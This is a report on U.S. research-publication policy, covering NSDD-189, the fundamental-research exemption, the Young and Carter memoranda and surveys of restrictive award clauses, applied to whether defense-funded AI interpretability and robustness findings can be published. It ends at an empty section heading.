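# Publishing defense-funded AI safety research: the fundamental-research exemption and its limits

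## What NSDD-189 says and how a research paper can be restricted

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) is the United States government's policy on openness in the science it funds. President Ronald Reagan signed it in September 1985, when the officials behind it were worried about Soviet collection of American technology. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), covers fundamental research, which is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary or restricted work. These results are to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and an agency that wants to control them on national security grounds has to classify them. The policy still applies to the artificial intelligence research that the Defense Department and the intelligence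 agencies fund at universities, including some research on AI safety.

A university team funded by a defense agency may want to post the paper and code for a new result in interpretability (research that explains what happens inside an AI model and why it behaves as it does) or adversarial robustness (an AI system's ability to keep working correctly when someone is trying to make it fail). This section explains what could stop the team from doing so.

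Safety researchers tend to post a preprint (a paper that no journal or conference has yet reviewed) as soon as it is ready, along with the code, so that outsiders can rerun the experiments and find mistakes. A finding about one generation of models may be of little use if it comes out a year late.

### Four routes of restriction

Classification is the most drastic restriction. The government marks information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret under an executive order, after which only people with a clearance and a need for the information may see it. A classified result cannot go on a preprint server in any form. Universities usually know in advance that a project will be classified, and many refuse the work. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a study that shaped NSDD-189, noted that most universities would not take classified projects and that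 some took them only in off-campus facilities.

A term in the award can also restrict a paper, without any secrecy marking. Usually this term is prepublication review, which requires researchers to show the sponsor a paper, talk or code release before making it public. Some clauses only let the sponsor comment, while others require its approval and so let it stop the paper. These restrictions depend on the university agreeing to them, so the time to object is before it signs.

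Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as hardware. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover technology with both civil and military uses, and the State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover arms. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is legally a "deemed export", so a conversation in the laboratory can raise the same problem as a shipment abroad. The fundamental-research exemption keeps most university work outside these controls by excluding the publishable results of fundamental research. Under the EAR, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, the exemption generally applies if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions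 for national security or proprietary reasons. An award term that restricts publication can therefore both delay the paper and put the exemption at risk.

The last route is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Nobody needs a clearance to handle it, but whoever holds it must limit access and keep it on computer systems that meet set security standards. They cannot post it publicly until the agency lifts the control. The category dates from 2010, but the scientists who argued over secrecy in the 1980s faced a forerunner. The Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data* described a stamp reading "sensitive", with no basis in the classification rules, that officials used to keep foreign nationals away from certain research.

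### Awards and budget categories

The restrictions a team faces depend partly on the kind of award. A grant supports research for a public purpose, and the agency is mostly uninvolved after providing the money. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose, but the agency takes a substantial part in the work. Both are assistance awards. Under a procurement contract, the government buys research for its own use, and standard government purchasing clauses apply. An "other transaction" is a negotiated agreement outside most of those purchasing rules, so the parties set the publication terms in the agreement itself.

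Reagan's directive names grants, contracts and cooperative agreements but not other transactions. That omission matters more now because the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) urged agencies in August 2026 to use other transactions for eligible research, prototype and production projects. A team funded this way has a good argument that the policy still protects it, since the directive's ban on restrictions applies to all "federally-funded fundamental research", regardless of the type of agreement. The Defense Department (called the Department of War in its own documents since September 2025) also accepts that such projects can be fundamental research. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026) says the department's security reviews of fundamental research cover grants, contracts and other transactions.

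The Pentagon also sorts its research money into numbered budget categories. Basic research (6.1) is done to gain understanding, with no particular application in view. Applied research (6.2) is aimed at a recognised military need. Advanced technology development (6.3) involves building and testing components and prototypes. A study of how language models store facts might be 6.1. Turning the study's method into a general technique for detecting tampering with military models would look like 6.2, and fitting that technique into a prototype for a field trial would look like 6.3.

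These numbers became a rough stand-in for the definition of fundamental research soon after the directive. Raloff described the practice of the time in *Controls on Sensitive Research* (1986), a report for a materials-science journal. The Air Force allowed unrestricted communication of all unclassified 6.1 and 6.2 work at universities, and of unclassified 6.1 work in industry and its own laboratories, except where privacy or trade secrets were involved. It screened 6.2 work (which the department then called "exploratory development") case by case when it was done outside universities. The other services were somewhat stricter, and a small number of their 6.2 contracts with universities warned that export controls might apply. A Pentagon-wide directive, still a proposal in 1986, would have allowed unrestricted communication across the department for 6.1 and 6.2 work at universities and 6.1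 work in industry, but it did not include category 6.3.

One official gave Raloff an example of 6.2 work that would need review. Suppose engineers developing a weapon go back to study how one of its materials behaves, and the study is likely to reveal how vulnerable the weapon is in different environments. The Air Force would then want the publication to describe the material's characteristics but leave out its use in the weapon. Robustness research on AI closely fits this example because its results describe how systems fail. By the official's reasoning, a paper could describe a general weakness of image classifiers but should leave out the weaknesses of a particular military targeting system.

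### From the Corson panel to the directive

The argument that led to NSDD-189 began before Reagan took office. Branscomb, in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985), traced it to a 1976 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The argument had become bitter by 1982. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared Soviet intelligence to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and said universities' dislike of regulation was one of the weaknesses it exploited. That August, the Pentagon had nearly 150 papers withdrawn from an optical engineering conference in San Diego days before it opened. Corson, who described both episodes in *What price security?* (1983), said many of the San Diego papers would probably still appear in the published proceedings. He attributed such incidents partly to confusion about how the regulations applied to academic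 science.

Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, had by then chaired a National Academy of Sciences study of the question, sponsored by the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. His panel was hard to dismiss as a lobby for professors because its 19 members included a former under secretary of defense, a former director of the National Security Agency and four executives of high-technology companies. All held Secret clearances, six received intelligence briefings at the highest level, and the panel's conclusions were unanimous.

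The panel agreed with the government that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology on a large scale and that a substantial part of the loss did damage, but it disagreed about how the technology was getting out. The losses came through legal and illegal sales, third countries and espionage, and the National Academies report found "a strong consensus" that universities and open scientific communication had contributed very little. On campus, the panel worried more about know-how, the practical skill that a visitor gains by working on a project for a long time and that a published paper doesn't convey. It weighed the small loss against the harms of secrecy, which were slower science, fewer trained researchers, and findings that take longer to reach American industry and the armed forces. It called its preferred policy "security by accomplishment".

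Three years later the Pentagon published contrary evidence. According to Raloff, its 1985 report on Soviet acquisition gave a Soviet estimate that data from some 35 conferences had saved about 100 man-years of military research. The estimate shows that the Soviets did target open meetings, but the saving is modest for a superpower's military research and does little to undermine the panel's ranking of the channels.

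Corson's panel did not recommend complete openness, though. It sorted university research into three groups. By far the largest should be free of any restriction, and some work plainly called for classification. Between them lay a small "gray area" where limited controls short of classification made sense. To fall into it, a technology had to meet four tests together:

- it is developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application;
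- it has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves process or production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly nations with controls as secure as its own.

Even in those cases, the panel proposed only limited controls. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from participating directly in the project. It could also ask to receive manuscripts when the publisher did, and would then have 60 days to seek changes. It could not order changes, and the university kept the right to publish. The panel also wanted the government to count the restrictions it imposed regularly and not to apply the EAR or ITAR in such cases.

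The Corson report named microelectronics as the most visible gray area at the time. AI would probably now meet the report's first test, that a technology is developing rapidly and moves quickly from basic science to application. The fourth test requires that the information be available only from the United States or from friendly countries with equally secure controls. Interpretability and robustness research would have much more trouble meeting it, because researchers in many countries, including China, publish on the same problems.

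He also described a voluntary arrangement in which cryptographers sent their papers to the National Security Agency for comment while submitting them to journals. The agency had reviewed about 50 papers and suggested changes to perhaps a couple, and a few researchers had declined to take part. Cryptography was so small that everyone in it knew everyone else, so the panel doubted that other fields could copy this, and AI safety is much larger than cryptography was then.

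The Academy's president warned in the front matter of the National Academies report that turning its principles into government action was "by no means assured", and the dispute went on for three more years. In 1985 the presidents of 12 scientific and engineering societies wrote to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that the Pentagon was in effect creating a new category of classification that limited unclassified papers to selected audiences, usually United States residents. They refused to run closed sessions for such papers. Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, credited the National Security Council with bringing the two sides together and the White House science office with two years of work on a settlement. He also praised the Pentagon's Richard Perle, whose understanding of the scientists' difficulties he said had made the dispute much less bitter. A draft of the directive had circulated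 in May 1984. Reagan signed the final text on 21 September 1985, and the White House announced it six days later.

### The directive, clause by clause

NSDD-189 is little more than a page long. It opens by defining fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research, along with industrial development, design, production and product utilization, whose results are ordinarily restricted for proprietary or national security reasons.

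NSDD-189 defines research as fundamental if people ordinarily publish it, regardless of how dangerous the results are. A method for breaking a language model's safeguards can therefore qualify as easily as a theorem about why the safeguards fail, which helps the team with the robustness paper. But the definition is somewhat circular, because if a sponsor and a university agree to restrict a project's results, that agreement becomes evidence that the project was never fundamental. The text also leaves unclear whether "ordinarily" refers to the habits of a field or to the terms of one project.

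A specialist at the American Association for the Advancement of Science told Raloff that scientists had not commonly used the phrase "fundamental research" before the 1984 draft. Officials applying it admitted that one contract manager's "applied" work could be another's "fundamental" work, and a security official at the Energy Department guessed that people there used at least ten definitions. People also disagreed about where the research had to take place. The directive refers to "colleges, universities, and laboratories". Branscomb read this as covering, in principle, open work in corporate and national laboratories, while Raloff reported that the policy did not formally address industrial contracts or in-house government research. The disagreement matters for AI because companies and independent non-profit groups do much of the safety research.

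The next sentence is the one universities quote most: "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." It states a qualified aim and would be weak on its own. The directive doesn't define "products." The word surely covers papers and can naturally be read to include data and code, but in 1985 nobody had reason to ask whether it covered the trained weights of a neural network.

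Under NSDD-189, where national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research, "the mechanism for control" is classification. An official who is uneasy about a paper cannot restrict it with an informal request or an improvised marking. The agency has to classify the information, under rules that limit who may do so and on what grounds, and accept that many universities will then turn the project down. Reagan's 1985 directive went further than Corson's panel had asked in 1982. The panel wanted a gray area with mild contractual controls for a few fast-moving technologies, but the directive has no such category. Apart from what statutes provide, results are unrestricted unless they are classified. Proposals for a middle category for risky AI findings are therefore closer to the panel's recommendation than to the directive.

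Agencies must also decide whether classification is appropriate "prior to the award", so that the university knows what it is accepting. Corson had seen two problems with fixing the rules in advance. Nobody knows beforehand what the research will find, and contracting officers (the officials who can bind the government to an award) may protect themselves by adding unnecessary restrictions. The directive addresses the first problem by also requiring agencies to review awards periodically "for potential classification". Even after the award is signed, then, our team could start a harmless interpretability project and arrive at something that the agency decides to classify. The directive gives the agency no milder option at that stage, which probably makes late intervention rarer but more severe.

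The closing sentence forbids restrictions on "the conduct or reporting" of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The word "conduct" extends the protection beyond publishing to matters such as who may work on the project, but the exception limits this protection. Within weeks, Branscomb called the exception a second, "more subtle" way for agencies to impose restrictions, after classification. He was referring to the laws behind the export regulations. His concern was reasonable in 1986, when the ITAR had no explicit exemption for fundamental research. The regulations have since gained one for universities.

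Statutes that have less to do with trade can also restrict research. The Invention Secrecy Act allows the government to keep patent applications secret. Corson described a young researcher in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on a cryptographic invention in about 1978 and was eventually told by postcard that his work was Secret and that he was not to discuss it with anybody. More recently, Congress has attached conditions to research funding. According to the Association of American Universities, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 prohibits Pentagon funding for universities that conduct fundamental research with listed foreign entities, and the fiscal 2026 act extends such limits. Congress can keep enlarging the exception in this way without any change to NSDD-189.

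The executive branch has also widened the directive's exception. Reagan's text mentions only statutes, but when the Pentagon's John Young reaffirmed the directive in a later memorandum, he allowed restrictions required "by statute, regulation, or Executive Order", in the wording given by the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. This matters for CUI because some kinds of CUI rest on a regulation or a government-wide policy rather than a specific statute.

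### Legal force and present status

NSDD-189 is a presidential order, which the White House (1985) described as "a directive to the heads of executive branch departments and agencies". It is not a law passed by Congress or a regulation. Officials have to follow it, but a researcher whose sponsor ignores it would have a hard time enforcing it in court. She is better off relying on the written terms of her award and on the exemption in the export regulations, which have the force of law.

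A later president could cancel the directive with a signature. Presidential directives generally stay in force until a president revokes or replaces them, and none appears to have revoked or replaced this one, though its phrase "the policy of this Administration" might suggest that it lapsed when Reagan left office. The law firm's analysis in Mondaq, which discusses events of February 2026, calls NSDD-189 "still-current". The Pentagon also still uses "fundamental research" as a category. In January 2026 Emil Michael, the department's research chief, tightened security rules in a memorandum entitled "Fundamental Research Security Initiatives and Implementation". The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* presented the memorandum as a defence against foreign influence and the theft of intellectual property.

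The White House strategy of August 2026 takes the same approach. Its chapter on research security builds on National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which President Trump issued at the end of his first term to protect federally funded research from foreign interference. The new measures include tracking the recipients of federal money, vetting proposals, and barring high-risk entities, such as listed Chinese military companies, from receiving fundamental-research funds. These measures affect who gets the money and who takes part, but they don't give sponsors any new power to hold back an unclassified paper. The lawyers writing in Mondaq still think the premise that open university research is a strategic advantage for the United States is under pressure, and that restrictions aimed at collaborators could lead to stricter export controls.

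## The view that defense-funded safety findings can be published

The idea that open university research makes the country stronger has long had influential supporters inside the government, though the Mondaq lawyers think it is under pressure. Pentagon research officials have defended it alongside university associations and scientific advisers. The case that our team can publish its robustness paper relies on two of their arguments, that the Defense Department has ordered its own officials not to restrict research of this kind and that the armed forces gain more from open results than they lose.

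### The reaffirmations of 2001, 2008 and 2010

Harold Brown, a former defense secretary and co-chair of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, wrote to President George W. Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, with a technology council's concerns about export controls and fundamental research. Seven weeks after the attacks of September 2001, Rice (2001) replied that NSDD-189 "shall remain in effect" and that the administration would make sure officials followed it. She reasoned that the armed forces depended less and less on their own research for the innovations that kept them superior, so they needed healthy open science outside the military.

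Rice's letter is good evidence that the directive outlived the Reagan administration, whose policy it was written to state. But she promised to keep it in effect only "in the interim", while the Bush administration reviewed the export controls that affect basic research.

Universities tended to interpret their protection broadly. In a handout on the directive, the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, correctly noted that classification was the means of keeping research secret and that nobody had revoked the policy. But it also credited the directive with excluding university research from export controls, an exclusion that comes from the export regulations and does not appear in Reagan's text.

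Agencies still added restrictions after Rice's assurance. In the summer of 2008, Jacques Gansler, a former under secretary of defense, and Alice Gast, a former vice president at MIT, wrote that many institutions had reported more limits on publishing and on who could take part in projects. The two had chaired a National Research Council committee on science and security after the attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they also worried that agencies were labelling more projects "sensitive but unclassified", a label much like the improvised stamp of the 1980s.

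John Young, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, had just responded to concerns of this kind. In *Contracted Fundamental Research*, dated 26 June 2008, he told the military services and defense agencies not to restrict the results of fundamental research unless they classified the results or another legal rule required the restriction. He also revived a 1987 definition for officials to use in deciding which awards counted as fundamental research. Each service and agency had until 15 July to report how it would train its staff.

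Ashton Carter, Young's successor and later defense secretary, issued a fuller version of the memorandum on 24 May 2010, the Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010). Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, described the two memoranda as nearly identical and could not see what had prompted the second. Carter wrote that he was addressing "residual issues", which suggests that Young's order had not settled matters in practice. Carter's added passages on subcontracts and later-stage research funding are useful to AI researchers because so much of their work is part of larger programmes.

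### What Carter's memorandum requires

Carter made the presumption of openness depend on which budget category pays for the work and where the work is done. A researcher can usually check both before writing a proposal.

| Type of work | Treatment under the 2010 memorandum |
|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1), at a university or in industry | Fundamental research |
| Applied research (6.2), on a university campus | Fundamental research, with a rare exception |
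| Applied research (6.2), off campus | No presumption |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) and above | Officials may choose to leave it unrestricted |
| Unclassified subcontract, whatever the main contract | Unrestricted, if the prime contractor and the performer determine that it is fundamental research and the defense agency certifies this |

The exception for applied research on campus applies only if two conditions are met. The work must be highly likely to disclose the performance of military systems, or manufacturing technologies, that are unique and critical to defense, and the parties must have recorded the restrictions in the award. An official who becomes concerned about a campus paper halfway through a project therefore cannot use this exception if the award contains no restrictions.

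Carter's memorandum also instructs program managers, the officials who plan and supervise research programmes, not to structure or run an unclassified fundamental-research award in a way that subjects it to export controls, publication restrictions or limits on foreign researchers. This wording matters because a sponsor can restrict a project without writing a publication clause. For instance, if a program manager sent an interpretability team export-controlled military imagery for its experiments, the data could subject the team's work to those controls.

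Young had allowed "rare exceptions" to these rules, and Carter did too but required senior managers in the service or agency to approve each one. Both men also told the heads of the services and agencies to personally review any controls on campus research and to agree that a statute, regulation or executive order required them. A program manager who only wants to approve papers before publication cannot cite such a rule.

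The subcontract provision covers a common arrangement. For example, a defense contractor building a prototype under a contract that restricts publication might hire a university to find out why image classifiers fail in fog. The contractor would normally pass its restrictions down to the university. Under Carter's rule, it should not do so if the two organisations have scoped and negotiated the university's part as fundamental research and the defense agency has certified it as such.

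The exemption has gaps where much AI safety research is done. A company or independent non-profit that does applied research off campus gets no presumption in its favour. It can still argue that its work meets the general definition in NSDD-189, since Carter's narrower definition lists what contracted fundamental research "includes" and so may not be exhaustive, but it will have to persuade the contracting officer. Carter also did not ban prepublication review outright. He required any review or publication limit to appear explicitly in the award and to match the solicitation, the public notice inviting proposals, so a team can at least discover the restriction before it applies.

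### The policy in 2025 and 2026

No later memorandum appears to have withdrawn or amended Carter's. The National Academies, in *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023), called it the most recent reaffirmation of the directive, and the Pentagon does not seem to have issued another in 2025 or 2026. Evidence about the policy's current status is therefore indirect, though most of it favours openness.

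The Congressional Research Service told Congress in *Federal Research Security Policies* (May 2025) that the NSDD-189 framework "has largely persisted". Its analysts distinguished between controlling information, as classification and export law do, and policing the relationships of people who receive federal money. Recent research-security rules mostly do the second. The analysts also described a government-wide public access policy under which agencies must require the free release of publications and supporting data, without an embargo. A team with a federal grant may therefore have a duty, as well as permission, to make its paper public.

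The Pentagon's recent documents fit this description. Its 2026 decision matrix, which officials use to check research proposals for foreign ties, still takes its definition of fundamental research from NSDD-189 (Department of War, 2026). Officials are directed to examine a researcher's foreign recruitment programmes, funding, patents and links to listed organisations. The matrix does not list publishing the results as a risk factor, and the department calls international collaboration an important way of promoting progress in fundamental research. The department's January 2026 measures, which include yearly spot checks of awards, also target foreign ties.

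In its August 2026 strategy, the White House describes American research as both open and "more secure", and asks agencies to roll back over-classification that keeps experts from contributing. The strategy's passage on research security does not mention NSDD-189, so it cannot count as a formal reaffirmation of that directive. Being free to publish also does not guarantee funding. The Pentagon ordered 30 universities to investigate their ties with foreign adversaries by the end of August or risk losing access to federal money, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026).

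### Why openness might serve defense

Rice's point about military innovation has become stronger since 2001, especially for AI. In its strategy, the White House concedes that the private sector has critical capabilities that the government lacks. When the Pentagon uses a model that a company built, the company is usually the one that can fix it. If a university team reports a weakness only to its military sponsor, the people who train the model may not learn of it. If the team publishes, every developer whose model has the same weakness can start work on a fix, and the armed forces benefit from the fix in the next version they buy.

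Publication also improves the research. When a team claims to have hardened an image classifier, outside researchers can test the claim by trying to break it, whereas a small circle of cleared reviewers will make fewer and less aggressive attempts. Open work also gives the sponsor a wider choice of researchers. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that foreign-born people make up more than a fifth of the American science and engineering workforce and a similar share of graduates in those subjects from American universities. Some of these people could not work on a project that limited foreign participation, and young academics of any nationality have good reason to avoid work they cannot publish.

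An obvious objection is that adversaries can read the papers too. The Corson panel found in 1982 that universities had contributed very little to Soviet gains, but that finding is over forty years old and concerned a different country. In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major civilian funder of basic research, asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, to revisit the question.

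JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) found enough verified cases of misconduct to justify concern, though it could not establish how much misconduct there was. The Federation of American Scientists reported that it also found that some of what intelligence and law enforcement officials had interpreted as theft looked like ordinary sharing between colleagues. The report therefore treated hiding a foreign salary or a second laboratory as a breach of research integrity, which universities can address by requiring disclosure and enforcing it. Restricting papers that the scientist would have published anyway does not address this concealment.

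JASON concluded that it was "neither feasible nor desirable" to control fundamental research beyond the means in NSDD-189. It argued that the benefits of openness and of talented foreign researchers counted against closing off particular fields, and the Association of American Universities quoted this passage with approval. According to AIP, JASON recommended that the NSF reaffirm the directive's principles.

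To meet requirements in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and a later spending bill, the NSF asked JASON how it might identify and protect sensitive areas of research. In *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), JASON concluded that the principles of NSDD-189 remained valid despite considerable changes since 1985. According to the Congressional Research Service, the changes JASON cited included China's rise as a competitor, the internet's effect on research, the shorter path from academic work to commercial use, and the growing military importance of civilian technology. In slides for university research offices, COGR quoted JASON's judgment that its 2019 findings were "still entirely relevant".

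JASON's 2024 advice supports openness with some qualifications. JASON wanted the NSF to assess risk project by project, as Research Professional News reported in *National Science Foundation told it should assess research risks on project-by-project basis*, and thought university researchers should be more aware of security. Under this approach, the government would have no good reason to restrict interpretability as a field, but could still find a particular interpretability project risky. JASON was also advising a civilian agency. Its reasoning applies easily to a Pentagon grant for work on public models, but much less easily to a project that uses military data.

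The National Academies reached a similar position after 2001. Their National Research Council warned, in a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that poorly designed limits on access can hamper the people who would put information to good use. Agencies should weigh how much a control would burden researchers and the public against how well they expect it to work. Since laboratories abroad publish on the same problems, this test favours openness in much of AI safety, but it would not favour openness for a result that nobody else was close to finding.

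Neither side has good measurements. At a National Academies workshop, Jason Day of the Defense Department said there was an urgent need to understand the effects of research-security policies (National Academies, *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education*, 2025). The case for openness depends on expert judgment and on the old evidence about leaks. It deserves the most confidence where the methods and models are already public.

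### Applying the argument to safety research

Much interpretability and robustness research is of this kind. A campus team might use 6.1 money to study why a language model refuses some requests. It would download a model with publicly released weights, apply published techniques and measure which internal features drive the refusals. Researchers ordinarily publish such results, and the paper could not disclose a military system's performance because the experiment involves no such system. The project would fit both Reagan's definition and Carter's.

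The robustness team has nearly as good a case if it works on campus with 6.2 funding and attacks public image classifiers using public photographs. Its paper may help somebody fool a classifier, but Carter's exception concerns the performance of military systems, which the paper doesn't discuss. The case is weaker if the sponsor supplies the target. If the team ran the same attack on a classifier the Army uses to find vehicles, the classifier's error rates would describe how a military system performs, and the Army would have grounds to ask for restrictions in the award.

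All of this depends heavily on the sponsor labeling the project fundamental research from the start. Carter wrote that researchers are most likely to stay free of inappropriate restrictions when everyone clearly understands "at the outset" that the work is fundamental. He therefore told program managers to identify such work before they issue a solicitation. The solicitation should state that the agency expects the research to be fundamental, which lets the contracting officer choose clauses written for that kind of research.

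If the program manager skips the first step, the later ones can go wrong even if no one intends to restrict science. The contracting officer may use standard clauses that require approval before publication. A university that signs them accepts that restriction and could also lose the fundamental-research exemption. The team could then reasonably argue that its 6.1 funding creates a presumption of openness. But it would be asking an official to amend a signed award, and the national benefits of open science would not entitle it to ignore the clause in the meantime.

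A correct fundamental-research label may stop applying during a project. Carter told program managers and performers to monitor the work so that they could act if its character changed, for example if a study of public models became a test of a fielded system. A team that wants to publish should get the label in writing before it signs the agreement, and should discuss any such change with its sponsor before running the new experiments.

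## The view that the protection is weaker than it looks

If a team has to get the fundamental-research label in writing before it signs, its freedom to publish depends on an official agreeing to give it that label. University research offices, critics of government secrecy and civil-liberties lawyers have complained about this kind of dependence since the 1980s. They mostly read the policy the way Rice and Carter did, but they doubt that a researcher could make an agency follow it. They also argue that a sponsor can hold back a paper without classifying anything, through the terms of the current award or its control over the next award.

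### Enforcing the directive in court

Suppose a program manager refuses to let our team post its robustness paper, although the work is plainly unclassified fundamental research. A lawsuit that relied on NSDD-189 alone would probably fail. Judges rarely let private parties enforce a presidential directive unless it rests on a statute and gives those parties rights. NSDD-189 provides no remedy for people an agency wrongs, and Reagan named no statute as his authority for it.

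The First Amendment offers a better argument. In *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal district court in Washington found a confidentiality clause in a health department research award unconstitutional. According to *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), a joint report by COGR and the Association of American Universities (AAU), the State Department later put a nearly identical clause in a university's grant. The clause required the university to give 45 days' notice before releasing findings that might have adverse effects on the public or the agency, and it allowed an official to object. The university negotiated a change. The ruling had not stopped another agency from using nearly the same language some 16 years later, though it may have helped the university negotiate.

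The government can answer that a university that dislikes a review clause can turn down the money. One district court's decision also does not bind other judges, who tend to defer to the executive when it cites national security.

The team could instead sue for breach of its award, if the award contains a promise that it may publish. Recent litigation over cancelled grants has made this route less attractive. The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that First Amendment challenges can go to district courts, while contractual claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court mostly awards money, which is little use to researchers who want to publish soon. COGR and AAU wanted the government to put the purchasing regulations' statement of NSDD-189 principles into every unclassified research contract with a university,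 which would have given universities a contractual promise to rely on.

A president could also revoke or rewrite the directive without public comment or approval from Congress, and would not have to publish the replacement. A research office is more likely to take a complaint up the Pentagon's chain of command than to court. The office can cite the Young and Carter memoranda there, but the officials who hear the complaint work for the sponsor.

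### The loophole in the last phrase

Branscomb was not the only critic of the directive's exception for restrictions provided by statute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1986, called the exception a loophole. Its evidence came partly from a memorandum that the administration had circulated to Cabinet officers with the directive. The memorandum emphasised that agencies could still control unclassified information where a statute expressly authorised this, but it did not mention the need to keep scientific communication open or advise caution in using those powers.

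The administration had a sound legal reason for the exception. A president cannot cancel an act of Congress by directive, so agencies would have kept their statutory powers even if Reagan had left the phrase out. The memorandum's wording also limits the exception, because an official needs a law that Congress wrote to control such information, and a general duty to protect national security would not be enough. The critique is more persuasive about the memorandum's tone, since a Cabinet officer could easily have read it as a reminder of his powers and overlooked the policy of openness.

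Congress can widen the loophole quickly. Around the turn of the century, it moved all satellites, including research satellites, from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter ones. According to COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), this meant a university might need a licence for every foreign student or collaborator on unclassified satellite research. To apply for one, the university had to register as a provider of defense goods or services, which COGR thought was close to admitting that the work was not fundamental research.

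COGR wanted the government to declare that NSDD-189 prevented the State Department from applying its rules to this research. The directive was a weak basis for that request because the restrictions came from a statute. Most commercial satellites have since returned to the Commerce Department's rules. But if Congress ordered similar controls on some class of AI model, researchers studying those models could face the same problem even with the directive still in force. Young's broader wording also allows restrictions imposed by regulation or executive order, so the executive branch can add them without Congress.

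### What universities found in their awards

Most universities encounter restrictions in the draft awards that sponsors send them. John Shattuck, a Harvard vice president and former American Civil Liberties Union lawyer, compiled examples in 1984. Some came from contracts for social research unrelated to technology. The Harvard Crimson (1984) reported that negotiation had eventually removed most of the prepublication restrictions in one group of examples. An official in Harvard's research office said the university had settled most cases "in a very quiet way".

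Quiet settlements leave little evidence, so until 2003 universities had mostly anecdotes to show the government. That year, at the request of the White House science office, COGR and AAU recruited 20 universities to record the "troublesome clauses" they received. *Troublesome Clauses* (Hardy and McKeown, 2008) defined these as limits on publishing or disclosing findings, on foreign nationals taking part without the sponsor's approval, or on other access to a project and its results. The AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards* reported the first results in 2004. The associations repeated the exercise with the same universities in the second half of 2007.

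| | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses analysed | 138 | 180 |
| Limits on publication | 105 | 91 |
| Limits on foreign nationals | 29 | 26 |
| Export-control terms | no separate count | 26 |
| Other limits on access or release | 4 | 37 |
| University accepted the clause as proposed | 40 | 38 |
| University negotiated different wording | 60 | 84 |
| University refused the award | 15 | 16 |
| Unresolved when the survey closed | 23 | 42 |

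The Defense Department was the largest source of these clauses in both surveys, usually through its contractors. Companies with Pentagon money passed on 77 of the 138 clauses in the first survey and 88 of the 180 in the second, while the department itself sent 19 and 23 directly. The most common term was its standard disclosure clause, which requires a contracting officer to approve the release of unclassified information. It appeared 47 times in the first survey and 44 in the second. The intelligence agencies sent fewer clauses but focused more on who did the work. Nine of their 11 clauses in the first survey limited the participation of foreign nationals.

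In the first survey, nearly all the clauses came in contracts. By 2007 the universities had also found them in eight grants and seven cooperative agreements. COGR and AAU considered agency review of grant-funded findings "particularly questionable", because grants serve a public purpose. A grant or cooperative agreement for AI safety research may therefore also carry publication terms.

In one of the 2007 cases, NASA expected a university to hand over ownership of the software that was the main product of its contract. The university could then have published a paper but not the code, and the associations warned that it might lose the fundamental-research exemption as a result. A robustness paper whose main contribution is an attack program would carry the same risk.

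The other case involved the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. A university had worked for a year as a subcontractor to an information company, on terms it had negotiated and found acceptable, when the company told it that DARPA wanted every publication to include a warning that it might contain export-controlled information. Neither this university's subcontract nor that of another university on the project contained the requirement. Both universities protested, and the dispute was still open when the associations published their report.

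AAU said the survey results had partly prompted Young's memorandum of June 2008. The Pentagon was less sympathetic about export controls. Its inspector general had earlier recommended putting compliance clauses in contracts, and COGR objected that universities would find these "difficult, if not impossible" to renegotiate. When the Pentagon proposed such a rule, it called the rule a clarification of existing responsibilities, according to Inside Higher Ed, a higher-education news site. AAU feared that program managers would also put the language in contracts the rule did not cover.

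Universities reported 26 export-control terms in the 2007 survey and hardly any four years earlier, which gives AAU's fear some support. COGR and AAU offered other explanations, including better reporting and contracting officers who added terms to protect themselves. Some of the clauses only restated universities' duty to obey the law, but such a clause can lead to a long argument about whether the research is subject to controls if it does not mention the exemption.

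These surveys cannot show how common restrictive clauses were, because the associations did not report how many awards had none. The counts also depended on how carefully each university looked and how it interpreted what it found. In 2007 the University of Maryland reported 33 clauses and Texas A&M none. Some universities may not have reported terms they considered acceptable. All the data predate the Young and Carter memoranda. They are good evidence that agencies and contractors ignored the directive fairly often in the 2000s, but they reveal little about how often AI researchers meet such clauses in 2026.

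### Pressure without a formal ban

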